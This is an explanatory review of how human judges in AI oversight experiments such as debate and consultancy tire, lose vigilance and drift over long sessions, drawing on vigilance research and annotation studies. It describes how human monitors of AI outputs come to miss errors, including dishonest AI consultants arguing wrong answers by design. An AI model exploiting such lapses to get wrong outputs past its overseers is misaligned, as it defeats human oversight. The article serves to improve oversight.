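# Fatigue, falling vigilance and drift in human judges during long AI oversight sessions

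## Human judges of AI arguments and how their sessions are organised

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind of answer they preferred. This method depends on people being able to tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true. Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep human decisions reliable when the AI system has more knowledge than the person checking it. In many of its experiments, a person reads arguments for one or more answers to a question and decides which answer is correct.

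That person is the judge, and one decision on one case is a judgment. Most judges make many judgments, over hours or weeks. During that time they may tire, lose vigilance (the ability to keep noticing rare or subtle errors), or start applying a different standard from the one they began with. If they do, an accuracy figure from an oversight experiment depends partly on when the judgments were made, and so does any training signal that a developer takes from judges late in a long day.

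Language models can also act as judges, and they do not tire. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that people judged debates more accurately than a leading model of the time, at 88% against 76%. Results with newer models are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that before reading a debate, model judges without any special instructions answered about 80% of the questions correctly, while people answered about 48% correctly. Debate then raised the people's accuracy, but the models' accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. There is therefore still a reason to use human judges, and to study how long they can judge usefully.

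### What one judgment involves

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, intended as a worst case of RLHF in which a single, unopposed expert argues for the wrong answer half of the time. In most of the paper's sessions, the experts were people, many from a university debate team, standing in for AI systems more capable than those of 2023.

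Both Michael's and Khan's teams used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Only the experts can read the story, which makes the judge a non-expert by design. The judge sees the question, two candidate answers and the arguments. Software marks the quotations in the arguments that match the story word for word. Much of the judge's work is therefore comparing claims with short quotations and noticing when one side has not answered the other.

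In the static protocols that Khan and colleagues ran, the judge reads a finished transcript of three rounds, at most 900 words long. In the interactive ones the judge can put questions between rounds, and typically waits 30 to 60 seconds for the next round to appear. The judge then divides probability between the two answers in steps of 5%, from 5% to 95%. The form does not accept 50%, and it requires a written explanation. A judgment counts as correct if the correct answer received the higher probability. Random assignment gives some judges more honest consultants than others, so for consultancy the researchers compute each judge's accuracy as

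accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with honest consultants + accuracy with dishonest consultants),

where an honest consultant is one assigned the correct answer. A judge who believes every consultant scores 50% on this measure, the same as guessing.

Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop, and score the outcome as

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 80% on the correct answer scores −0.42. With that 80% on the wrong answer the score is −2.42, and saying 50% at the outset gives −1. Under this rule another round is worth its price only if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. Debates between people supplied 0.09 bits per round on average, human consultancies only 0.01.

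The penalty makes fatigue harder to identify in this kind of data. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round. These judges may have been tired or impatient, but stopping early could also have been a reasonable, if unlucky, response to the penalty.

Carro and colleagues ask participants to answer each question before and after the arguments, rating their confidence from 0 to 100 each time. The questions concern scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, that most participants know little about. They therefore measure change in the same person on the same question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in their main debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy, though the fall was not statistically significant.

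### How three studies scheduled the work

The studies differ most in how often they used the same person.

| Study | Judges | Cases per judge | Text per case | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, who also debated | about 22 on average (413 in all) | about 1,000 words on average | hourly, whatever the score |
| Khan and colleagues | 21, selected from 30 | 47 in the test phase | up to 900 words | $35 an hour |
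| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 1 | up to 600 words in a debate | £10.40 to £19.63 an hour on average, by condition |

Michael and colleagues collected their cases between February and August 2023. Participants could log in at any time to take a turn, and the team also set aside hours each week so that debates could run almost live. A judge might therefore write a question, wait for both debaters, and come back later. Because a single judgment can include several pauses, it is hard to define time on task, meaning how long a judge has worked since the last rest. The researchers gave judges the correct answer after every case so that they could learn from their mistakes, and ranked them by average score on a leaderboard. They also added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, so one could not learn much about the judges from a difference between spring and summer accuracy alone.

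Khan and colleagues wanted judges to finish learning the task before measurement began. Recruits spent a week on 24 training questions with the correct answers shown, then a week on 24 harder questions without them. The researchers dropped those who agreed least with the other judges or wrote poor explanations. The remaining judges played a calibration game for an hour or two, so that their stated confidence would match how often they were right. They then completed seven trial batches over five weeks, with 144 questions and 2,362 judgments in total. The test batch came last, and judges had four weeks to complete it. Nobody received feedback after training, which limited learning but also meant that judges had no way to find out if their standards had slipped.

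The paper reports over a thousand hours of judging and 6,476 judgments, but gives no limit on daily work and no time per judgment. If the hours cover all the judgments, each took a little over nine minutes on average, and the 47 test cases add up to roughly seven hours. Spread evenly over four weeks, that is fewer than two cases a day, which would cause little fatigue. But a judge could also have left the batch until the end and done it in one long day, and the published results do not distinguish between these schedules.

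Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one case, so that one debate could not influence the next. Most participants saw a debate, and 80 saw a consultancy. To hold readers' attention, debaters were asked to keep each turn within 100 words. The study also included an attention check. The researchers kept 507 of about 690 recruits, removing people who failed the check or finished too quickly, and some chosen at random to balance the groups.

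A one-case design estimates how a fresh novice performs, without any learning or fatigue from earlier cases. It cannot show how someone judges a thirtieth case, and because no judge appears twice, it cannot separate a weak judge from a hard question. It also requires many people. With a small pool of repeat judges, researchers can train and select judges, estimate how good each one is, and compare protocols within the same person. A small pool is probably also closer to how a company would staff real oversight. But every judgment after the first comes from someone whom the earlier ones may have changed, and the results come from only 20 or so people. Reusing judges also uses up material, because a judge who has seen one question about a story knows too much to judge another. Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions for their human experiments.

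After the fourth trial batch, the researchers surveyed their 21 judges, and 16 replied. Three quarters of them found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 19% saw no difference. No one reported usually deciding after the first round, 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful, and 81% said that they relied mostly on quotations. Longer debate arguments were easier to judge for 56%, and another 38% were indifferent. This fits poorly with the idea that short turns spare the judge effort, although a longer argument can be easier to follow and still more tiring to read by the twentieth case. The survey took place weeks before the test phase, and its published findings cover protocols and strategies but not tiredness.

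Khan and colleagues report accuracy by protocol, judge, question and experiment, but not by a judgment's position in the session. The closest they come to a time series is accuracy in static debate across successive experiments, which stayed between 86% and 92%. Models, prompts and questions changed between those experiments, so this stability is weak evidence about the judges. Within each experiment, their software shuffled the questions for each judge, so later cases were not systematically harder and accuracy could fairly be plotted against position.

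Khan and colleagues read through the mistaken judgments and found inattentiveness (misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence) in 25% of the wrong decisions on debates and 11% of those on consultancies. Michael and colleagues, who used human experts and somewhat different definitions, put the shares at 38% and 20%. Attention does fail in these tasks, but it is harder to establish whether it fails more often late in a session, because such failures are rare overall. Judges in Khan's study got 12% of debates wrong, so inattentive errors occurred in about 3% of debates. One judge working through 47 cases would make one or two such errors, too few to show a trend for that person.

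### Fatigue, boredom, motivation and drift

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time in the morning and 80% by late afternoon, on cases of equal difficulty. One explanation is fatigue, a temporary decline in performance, or in willingness to exert effort, that work causes and rest reverses. If fatigue is the only cause, the judge should be back at 90% after a night's sleep.

Boredom comes more from repetition than from effort. A judge can get bored within minutes, on easy cases, and a different kind of case may help when rest would not. Motivation is how much the judge wants to get the answer right. It can fall over weeks, for instance when judges get no feedback on their answers, and a weekend off will probably not restore it. Better incentives or some feedback might help more. In practice, fatigue, boredom and low motivation overlap, because bored judges are often unmotivated and tired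 people find dull work duller.

Drift is a change over time in a judge's standard or reliability while the cases stay comparable. The term describes a pattern in the data, whatever its cause. Fatigue can produce drift, but so can experience. A rested and conscientious judge who has read 30 weak arguments may start to treat a mediocre one as strong, and rest would not obviously undo that.

Four changes in the judge matter for oversight, whatever their cause, and a fall in accuracy alone does not show which of them has occurred.

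- The judge may miss more errors, for example by passing over a quotation that contradicts the claim beside it. Psychologists call a fall in detection with time on task the vigilance decrement.
- The judge may put in less effort: fewer questions to the debaters, quicker decisions, thinner explanations. Accuracy can survive this for a while if the early cases got more care than they needed.
- The judge may lean more on the AI. In consultancy the averaged accuracy score can hide this completely. If accuracy rises from 90% to 96% with honest consultants and falls from 66% to 60% with dishonest ones, the average stays at 78%, yet the judge now accepts more falsehoods.
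- The judge's standard may shift, so that the same evidence leads to a different decision than it would have a day earlier. Khan and colleagues guarded against one version of this. They did not give each judge an exact half-and-half split of honest and dishonest consultants, because a judge who had agreed with the first several would then have had reason to start disagreeing.

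## The vigilance decrement: why errors are missed as time passes

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, yet they missed more and more blips as a shift went on. Noyes, in a short history of vigilance research, puts their shifts at eight hours. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

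### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth took the problem into the laboratory with a test that was easy and very dull. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face one step a second, and the participant's only job was to report when it skipped a step. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once every 100 seconds on average.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 National Research Council chapter on tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly until the end. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half hour returned to their original level of detection. Others had to listen for a telephone message while they watched, which lowered their detection overall. But when the only message came, an hour in, and encouraged them to try harder, their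 performance rose sharply. Mackworth also told one group that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but this made no difference.

The reason the telephone call worked is not obvious. Klein and Feltmate (2025), who review some 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement*, count both the call and the half-hour break as interruptions. They also report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. If they are right, a judge whose attention is fading may benefit more from a change of activity than from a reminder that the work matters.

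Later experiments found a similar curve with lights, tones and other displays. In a 1974 review, Teichner concluded that the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within a few minutes. These figures are group averages. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) points out that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve and that some studies find no decline at all. Researchers therefore cannot use Mackworth's results to determine how long any particular judge should work.

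### Two reasons for a missed error

Early researchers mostly counted missed targets. From 1963, many turned to signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to recognise a target from their readiness to report one. For a judge, the target is a wrong AI output. Each output seems more or less suspicious to the judge. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but a well-argued wrong output can look less suspicious than a badly argued correct one. The judge reports an error when their suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion.

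The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the judge reports as wrong. The false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that the judge reports as wrong by mistake. The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. Sensitivity and criterion are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

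Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average wrong output and the average correct one on the judge's scale of suspicion. When d′ is 0, the judge cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between those two averages. When c is 0, the judge is neutral, and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to report errors.

Suppose a judge starts the day with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The table shows two ways the hit rate could drop to 60% by the afternoon.

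| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Afternoon, more reluctant | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 76% |
| Afternoon, less sensitive | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 70% |

In both afternoons the judge misses twice as many errors as in the morning. The reluctant judge can still tell good outputs from bad about as well as before, but now wants more evidence before objecting. The less sensitive judge has become worse at telling them apart. (In that case c rises too, but only because the midpoint has moved. The judge still rejects 20% of the correct outputs.)

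A judge who has become reluctant to flag errors may only need to know how common errors are, or how much harm a missed one does. The same advice would do harm if the judge has lost sensitivity, because with a d′ of 1.10 that judge would have to reject 40% of the correct outputs to catch 80% of the errors again. Rest, shorter sessions or a clearer presentation of the evidence are more promising for a judge who has lost sensitivity.

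Consultancy fits this scheme directly, since the judge accepts or rejects a single answer. In a debate, the judge chooses between two answers, so a general reluctance to object cannot affect the choice. At most, the judge can favour one position, such as that of the first speaker. A pure change of criterion should therefore reduce accuracy in consultancy but very little in debate, whereas a loss of sensitivity should reduce it in both. The choice of protocol for long sessions therefore depends partly on whether sensitivity really falls.

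### Does sensitivity fall?

Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two 1963 papers. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report signals but no less able to perceive them. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch a clock hand for brief pauses and found that sensitivity (d′) fell. Their result is more worrying for debate because sensitivity fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives and so could not hold back a report.

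In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to reconcile conflicting findings about sensitivity. Reviewing the published tasks, he found that sensitivity (d′) fell only when events came fast, at least one every 2.5 seconds, and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Psychologists call tasks that require this use of memory successive tasks. In a simultaneous task, the display shows everything needed for the comparison. In his own experiment with sounds, hits and false alarms declined at both speeds and in both kinds of task, but d′ fell only in the fast successive task.

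See and colleagues concluded more broadly in 1995 that people get worse at telling signals from non-signals during a watch, in a wide variety of tasks. Their meta-analysis covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they took the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch and divided it by the square root of the mean square error, a measure of unexplained variation. The average effect was 0.71, and the vast majority of conditions showed some decline.

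Thomson and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2016. Growing reluctance to respond should lower both hits and false alarms, but false alarms are already so rare in most recent vigilance tasks that their rate can barely fall. The researcher then sees fewer hits with the same false alarms, which looks like a drop in sensitivity. For example, a judge of easy cases might catch 80% of wrong outputs at first and 60% later, without ever rejecting a correct one. Since z(0) is infinite, the analyst has to replace the false-alarm rate of zero with a small value, such as 1%. Measured d′ then drops from 3.17 to 2.58, even if the judge has only become more reluctant to reject outputs.

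To avoid this floor effect, Thomson's team ran an experiment that provoked more false alarms. Participants watched a stream of words for names of four-legged creatures. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets than everyday objects are. When the researchers compared responses to the targets and these lures, they found that participants still grew more reluctant to report targets over time, but their sensitivity did not fall.

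Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team overlooked large parts of the literature, but accept that a floor in false alarms can produce a spurious decline, as can periods when the observer has stopped responding or is guessing. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, criticize current methods mainly for this floor. They recommend adapting a task in which detection falls within three minutes, so that researchers can reproduce the decline several times in one sitting and elicit enough false alarms to measure sensitivity and criterion separately.

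McCarley and Yamani (2021) plotted how often people reported a signal against its strength, early and late in the session. Lower sensitivity makes this curve shallower, growing reluctance to report shifts it towards stronger signals, and lapses of attention appear as failures to report even obvious signals. The data supported all three changes. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies using the same method found only the reluctance and lapses to be robust.

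Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in a conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. They showed people a stream of images, 10% of which were targets that stayed on screen for 2.04 seconds instead of 1.64. Participants had to answer "short" or "long" every time, so the researchers could tell when someone had decided there was no target and when they had failed to respond. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, the criterion rose, while d′ did not change significantly. Failures to respond also became more common but did not account for the rise in the criterion.

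Growing reluctance is thus the best-supported part of the vigilance decrement. Sensitivity probably does fall in some tasks, especially fast ones that load memory, but the older estimates of this decline are hard to trust because the floor effect may have affected many of them. Lapses could be a particular problem in oversight. In the laboratory, an observer who drifts off often gives no response, which the researcher can count. But a judge who drifts off while reading still has to fill in the form and may guess or agree with the AI, so the lapse is recorded as an ordinary judgment. The written explanations that Khan and colleagues required might help expose such lapses.

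### Why performance falls

Signal detection theory describes these changes without explaining them. One explanation is that sustained attention draws on a limited mental resource, which the task uses up faster than the person can replace it. Hemmerich and colleagues support this with studies in which more demanding tasks produced steeper declines, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse. People also find this apparently undemanding work hard. Grier (2003) notes that vigilance tasks score high on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people's ratings of their own fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch.

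In the mindlessness theory, the explanation is nearly the opposite: the task is so monotonous that people stop thinking about it and carry on by routine, or let their minds wander. Participants do report more off-task thoughts as time passes, and often perform better when the task is more varied or engaging. But a mindless routine should feel easy, whereas vigilance tasks leave people strained and frustrated, with raised stress hormones. The theory also doesn't explain why harder tasks often produce steeper declines. Both theories may hold, each over part of the range of mental load. One experiment found marked declines at low and high load and none in between, although a later one did not replicate this.

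Resource control theory, proposed by Thomson and colleagues, assumes that a person's mental resources stay constant but that more of them go to other thoughts as time passes. According to the theory, the mind wanders by default, and keeping it on the task requires executive control, which weakens with time. Few researchers have tested the theory extensively. One study found no decline in executive control with time on task, and another found only a small correlation between the decline in control and the decline in detection. The theory also doesn't clearly explain why control would weaken.

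According to the opportunity-cost model, people weigh the benefit of continuing a task against the value of whatever else they could be doing, mostly without being aware of it. Their attention shifts when something else seems more worthwhile. This emphasis on motivation doesn't easily explain why the radar operators missed submarines, since they had a very strong reason to find them.

The theories imply different things about breaks and pay.

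| Theory | A break should | Higher pay should |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | help in proportion to its length | do little once the resource has run low |
| Mindlessness | help if it disrupts the routine, even when short | help only if it makes people think about the task |
| Resource control | help if it restores control over attention | help if it gives people a reason to exert control |
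| Opportunity cost | help if it makes other activities less tempting | help for as long as it outweighs them |

Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, which is consistent with all four explanations. Shorter interruptions are more useful for telling them apart. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. Thirty seconds is very little time to restore a depleted resource, and the observers who answered Mackworth's telephone improved without resting at all. Rewards also improve performance, but only briefly. Money should not help if a resource has run out, and if pay simply outweighed the alternatives, its effect should last as long as the pay does.

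Defenders of depletion can reply that people keep some resources in reserve. One proposal is that brain cells store glycogen, a form of sugar, which the brain draws on when the reward seems worth it. That would explain a short burst of effort, but Hemmerich and colleagues think the idea needs more evidence. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that depend on the task. A research team planning long sessions has better grounds for relying on interruptions than on bonuses.

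### From watching a clock to judging arguments

Most of this research used flashes, tones, clock hands, digits or single words. Reading two AI systems argue about a story is a different task, and some of the differences affect how large a decline to expect.

A transcript stays on the screen, whereas each skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals persist, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better when they control the pace. A judge who realises they did not take in the last paragraph can read it again. A tired judge may not bother, but the error is still there to find. The interactive protocols also give the judge short pauses between rounds, which may help. Observers in vigilance experiments can rest between events that arrive at regular intervals, and they perform worse when the intervals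 are unpredictable.

Events are also much less frequent than on the clock, which moved 60 times a minute, though other experiments have used rates such as 5 or 30. Even if every sentence counts as an event, one of Khan's 900-word transcripts has perhaps 45 events and takes roughly nine minutes to judge, which is about five a minute. At that rate Parasuraman's analysis predicts growing reluctance but no loss of sensitivity. The meta-analysis by See and colleagues is less reassuring, but only 4 of its 138 conditions were slow tasks with symbols such as letters and digits, the closest it comes to text. Sensitivity fell by 0.78 on average in the three successive tasks and did not decline in the one simultaneous task.

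Memory load makes the judge more likely to miss errors. Comparing a claim with the quotation beside it resembles a simultaneous task. But to notice that a debater never answered a point from the first round, the judge must remember that point through two more rounds. The judge also holds in memory a standard for what counts as good evidence. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recommends putting a reference standard on the display wherever possible, and for judges this could be a few sample arguments of known quality. Practice is less likely to help. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that the decrement disappeared in tasks that people had learned to do automatically over several hundred trials, but each new argument needs deliberate thought.

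Judging arguments is more interesting than watching a clock, at least for the first dozen cases. In several experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Loeb and colleagues later found that extra mental demand improves performance only up to a fairly low level, after which performance falls. Stakes may also matter. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not decline with time, and they contrast the possible consequences of missing a cancer with those of missing a signal in the laboratory. For a paid judge, the consequences of getting a question about a science-fiction story wrong are more like those of missing a laboratory signal.

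These findings make a steep fall in vigilance within half an hour unlikely for a judge who reads debates at their own pace. Vigilance could still decline more slowly over a day, since hardly any of these experiments lasted long enough to show that.

### When errors are rare

Errors are common in oversight experiments, where half of the consultants and one side in every debate argue for a wrong answer. People employed by a developer to check a capable system may be looking for one wrong output in twenty, or in several hundred, which is much closer to watching a radar screen for rare signals.

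People miss more targets when targets are rare, even before they tire. In a 1969 experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, observers reported a smaller share of them and made fewer false alarms, which suggests they were more reluctant to report a target. This reluctance grew over the session, most of all when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) stayed the same.

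Such reluctance can be rational. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best criterion. Applied to AI outputs, it is

β = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] / [V(H) + C(M)],

where V(CR) and V(H) are the values of accepting a correct output and catching a wrong one, and C(FA) and C(M) are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. β expresses the criterion as a ratio: how many times likelier the evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is correct before the judge should object. Suppose all four values and costs are equal. If half the outputs are wrong, β is 1. If one in twenty is wrong, it is 19.

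For the judge in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.68, a β of 19 corresponds to a c of about 1.75 and a hit rate of 18%. This judge misses more than four errors in five but achieves the maximum accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 95% for someone who accepts everything unread. Neutrality (β = 1) would be the best policy again only if a missed error counted 19 times as much as a false alarm.

Some of what looks like fatigue may therefore be learning. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people tend to report too many signals at first, then move towards the true number as they learn how rare signals are. A judge who has learned that the AI is nearly always right will presumably still believe it after a night's sleep.

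The process can also overshoot. Under what Gawron calls the vicious circle hypothesis, an observer who misses signals concludes that they are rarer than they are, becomes more reluctant to report them, and so misses more. Judges who never learn the correct answers get no feedback that would stop this. The usual accuracy figures would not reveal the problem. If one output in twenty is wrong, the judge who became reluctant in the afternoon would go from 80% to 90% accuracy while missing twice as many errors.

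How often signals appear in training affects later detection. Studies cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who trained with frequent signals later detected more, whatever the rate in the test. Gawron reports that frequent signals in training lead operators to expect too many on duty, and that rarer signals in training reduced the later decline. Both can be true if training with frequent signals raises initial detection and so leaves more room for decline. Judges who practise on material that is half wrong and then check an AI that is seldom wrong should do well in the first hour and markedly worse afterwards, whether or not they are tired.

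## Falling effort and shorter deliberation

An observer in a vigilance experiment can do little except watch or stop watching, but a judge can reduce effort in several ways. They can skim the transcript, skip its last round, or repeat their previous answer. They can also stop at the first cue that seems good enough, such as a quotation that the software has marked as genuine, without checking whether it supports the claim beside it. Researchers who study paid online work call this satisficing, which means doing the least that the employer will accept.

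A judge who settles for good-enough answers may still be able to judge as well as ever. According to *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, the opportunity-cost model predicts that people reduce their effort over time if the reward stays fixed. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection*, a review, describes an experiment in which two groups reported mental fatigue but only one expected a reward. The group that expected no reward made less effort, moved their eyes less often and blinked more. Part of the loss was therefore due to unwillingness, though the review finds limited objective evidence that motivation is the main cause.

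### How falling effort shows in the records

Time per judgment is the easiest sign of falling effort to record. At 250 words a minute, a 900-word transcript takes 3.6 minutes to read, so a judge who answers after 90 seconds has not read all of it. A long time is weaker evidence that the judge read carefully. Judges paid a fixed sum per case gain by hurrying, but those in Khan's and Michael's studies were paid by the hour, and a judge paid that way can read carelessly at a normal pace.

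Software can also count the quotations or sources that a judge opens, but only if the interface hides them behind a click, because reading a quotation printed in the transcript leaves no record. The click adds a little work, which might discourage a tired judge from checking.

Shorter written explanations can also be a sign of falling effort, and Khan's data could show whether judges' explanations got shorter. But a judge can fill space by repeating a debater's words, and practised judges may write more concisely. Checking whether an explanation mentions the evidence that decides the case is more informative than measuring its length, though it requires someone to read the explanation.

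Runs of identical answers are easy to count and easy to misread. If answers come in random order and the possible answers have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the average run has a length of about

L = 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²).

With two equally common answers, L is 2. A careful judge who works through 47 such cases, the number in Khan's test phase, has a slightly better than even chance of giving the same answer at least six times in a row. A run of identical answers therefore means little until one compares it with the runs that the mix of correct answers would produce.

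### Longer runs in a sentiment corpus

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. After training on 65 tweets, the students worked through seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. They had five labels to choose from, but mostly used positive, negative and neutral. The tweets had no known right answers, so the researchers measured agreement, using a version of the kappa statistic:

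κ = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where A is the share of pairs of labels that match and k is the number of labels available. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means that any two students agreed on about 94% of the tweets at first and 68% at the end.

The students' runs of identical labels grew longer over the same period, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two of the students and weak for the third. From batch 5, when agreement fell most steeply, those two students also had more frequent runs of at least five identical labels. The researchers interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

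Three people are too few to show how common such a change is, and the mix of labels could explain the longer runs. The finished corpus is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If tweets with that mix came in random order, fully attentive students would produce an average run of 1.6. With 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would be 1.85. The study suggests a rest break or a discussion of the labels when the average passes a threshold such as 1.8, but a batch with the second mix would pass it even if the students were fully attentive.

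Falling agreement has other possible causes. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Three people working separately would rarely reach the same tweet in the same minute unless they had started together and kept pace. The students may therefore have done some of the early work in joint sittings, where they could talk. If so, part of the apparent decline came from those sittings ending.

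According to Abdulmumin and colleagues, the university calendar also mattered. Batch 5 coincided with end-of-quarter tests, and batch 7 overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The students may have been short of time, tired from other work or less interested by then. The analysis follows them over ten weeks but does not show whether their runs grew longer during a sitting, so it does not measure the effect of time on task.

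### Sudden lapses among image labellers

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used a much larger sample in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They paid 2,571 online workers $1.50 each to sort 200 small, low-resolution photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. The task took 15 minutes on average, or about 4.5 seconds an image. After every 20 images, the workers saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records the order in which each worker saw the images.

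Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick used that order in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) to compare each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images and the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%), nine of whom had passed the attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the losses.

Mou and colleagues picked three of these workers to simulate human experts for a system that decides which cases to hand to a person. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply, and passed only six of the ten attention checks. Worker 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120, then returned to the initial level, and passed nine checks. Worker 54 improved at first, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered, and passed eight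 checks. The researchers chose these workers because their accuracy changed in distinct ways, so they are not typical even of the 18.

None of the three workers declined steadily. Almost all of worker 1004's drop in accuracy came from a stretch of about 20 images, or a minute and a half at the average pace. Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy, so this worker was hardly looking at the images. A lapse of that length would include only one attention check, and workers could fail two and still pass. The comparison of halves also depends on when a lapse occurs. If the same lapse had come at image 70, worker 1004 would have appeared to improve.

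Some workers would lose more than 10 points by luck alone. A worker who is equally careful throughout is as likely to make any given mistake in the first half as in the second. Losing more than 10 points takes at least 11 more mistakes in the second half than in the first. The average worker was right 95% of the time and so made only 10 mistakes in all, too few to lose that much. A worker with 20 mistakes would have to make at least 16 of them in the second half, which has a probability of 0.4%. For a worker with 30 mistakes, the probability of losing more than 10 points is 1.4%.

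The number of drops to expect from chance therefore depends on how many workers were well below average. *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, a later analysis of the same dataset, gives the workers' range as 71% to 100% but not the full distribution. If a tenth of the workers made 20 mistakes, another 2% made 30 and the rest made 10 or fewer, chance would produce about two such drops. Most of the 18 drops are therefore probably real. But any chance drops are most likely to be among the nine workers who passed the checks, and two would be a substantial share of those nine.

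Luck would also produce as many large gains as large drops, but Mou and colleagues count only the drops. The number of workers who gained more than 10 points would be a useful comparison, although practice would increase that number. The average accuracy at each position in the session would also help. If every worker lost two points, few would cross the 10-point threshold, but the average over 2,571 people would show the decline clearly.

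### Workers who stayed for months

Fifteen minutes may be too short for effort to fall much. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) analysed three collections of work on images that took three to nine months to build. Workers described parts of a picture in short phrases, wrote and answered questions about a picture, or checked whether such questions and answers were right, 50 at a time. For the first two tasks, accuracy was the share of a worker's contributions that a majority of other workers judged true. For the checking task, it was how often a worker voted with the majority.

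| Task | Workers included, out of all | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed, even though the busiest 1% of describers had each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days. Individual workers' accuracy was also stable. For those with at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on their first five predicted accuracy on their last tenth with a typical error of 3.4 percentage points, half the error from assuming that every worker was average.

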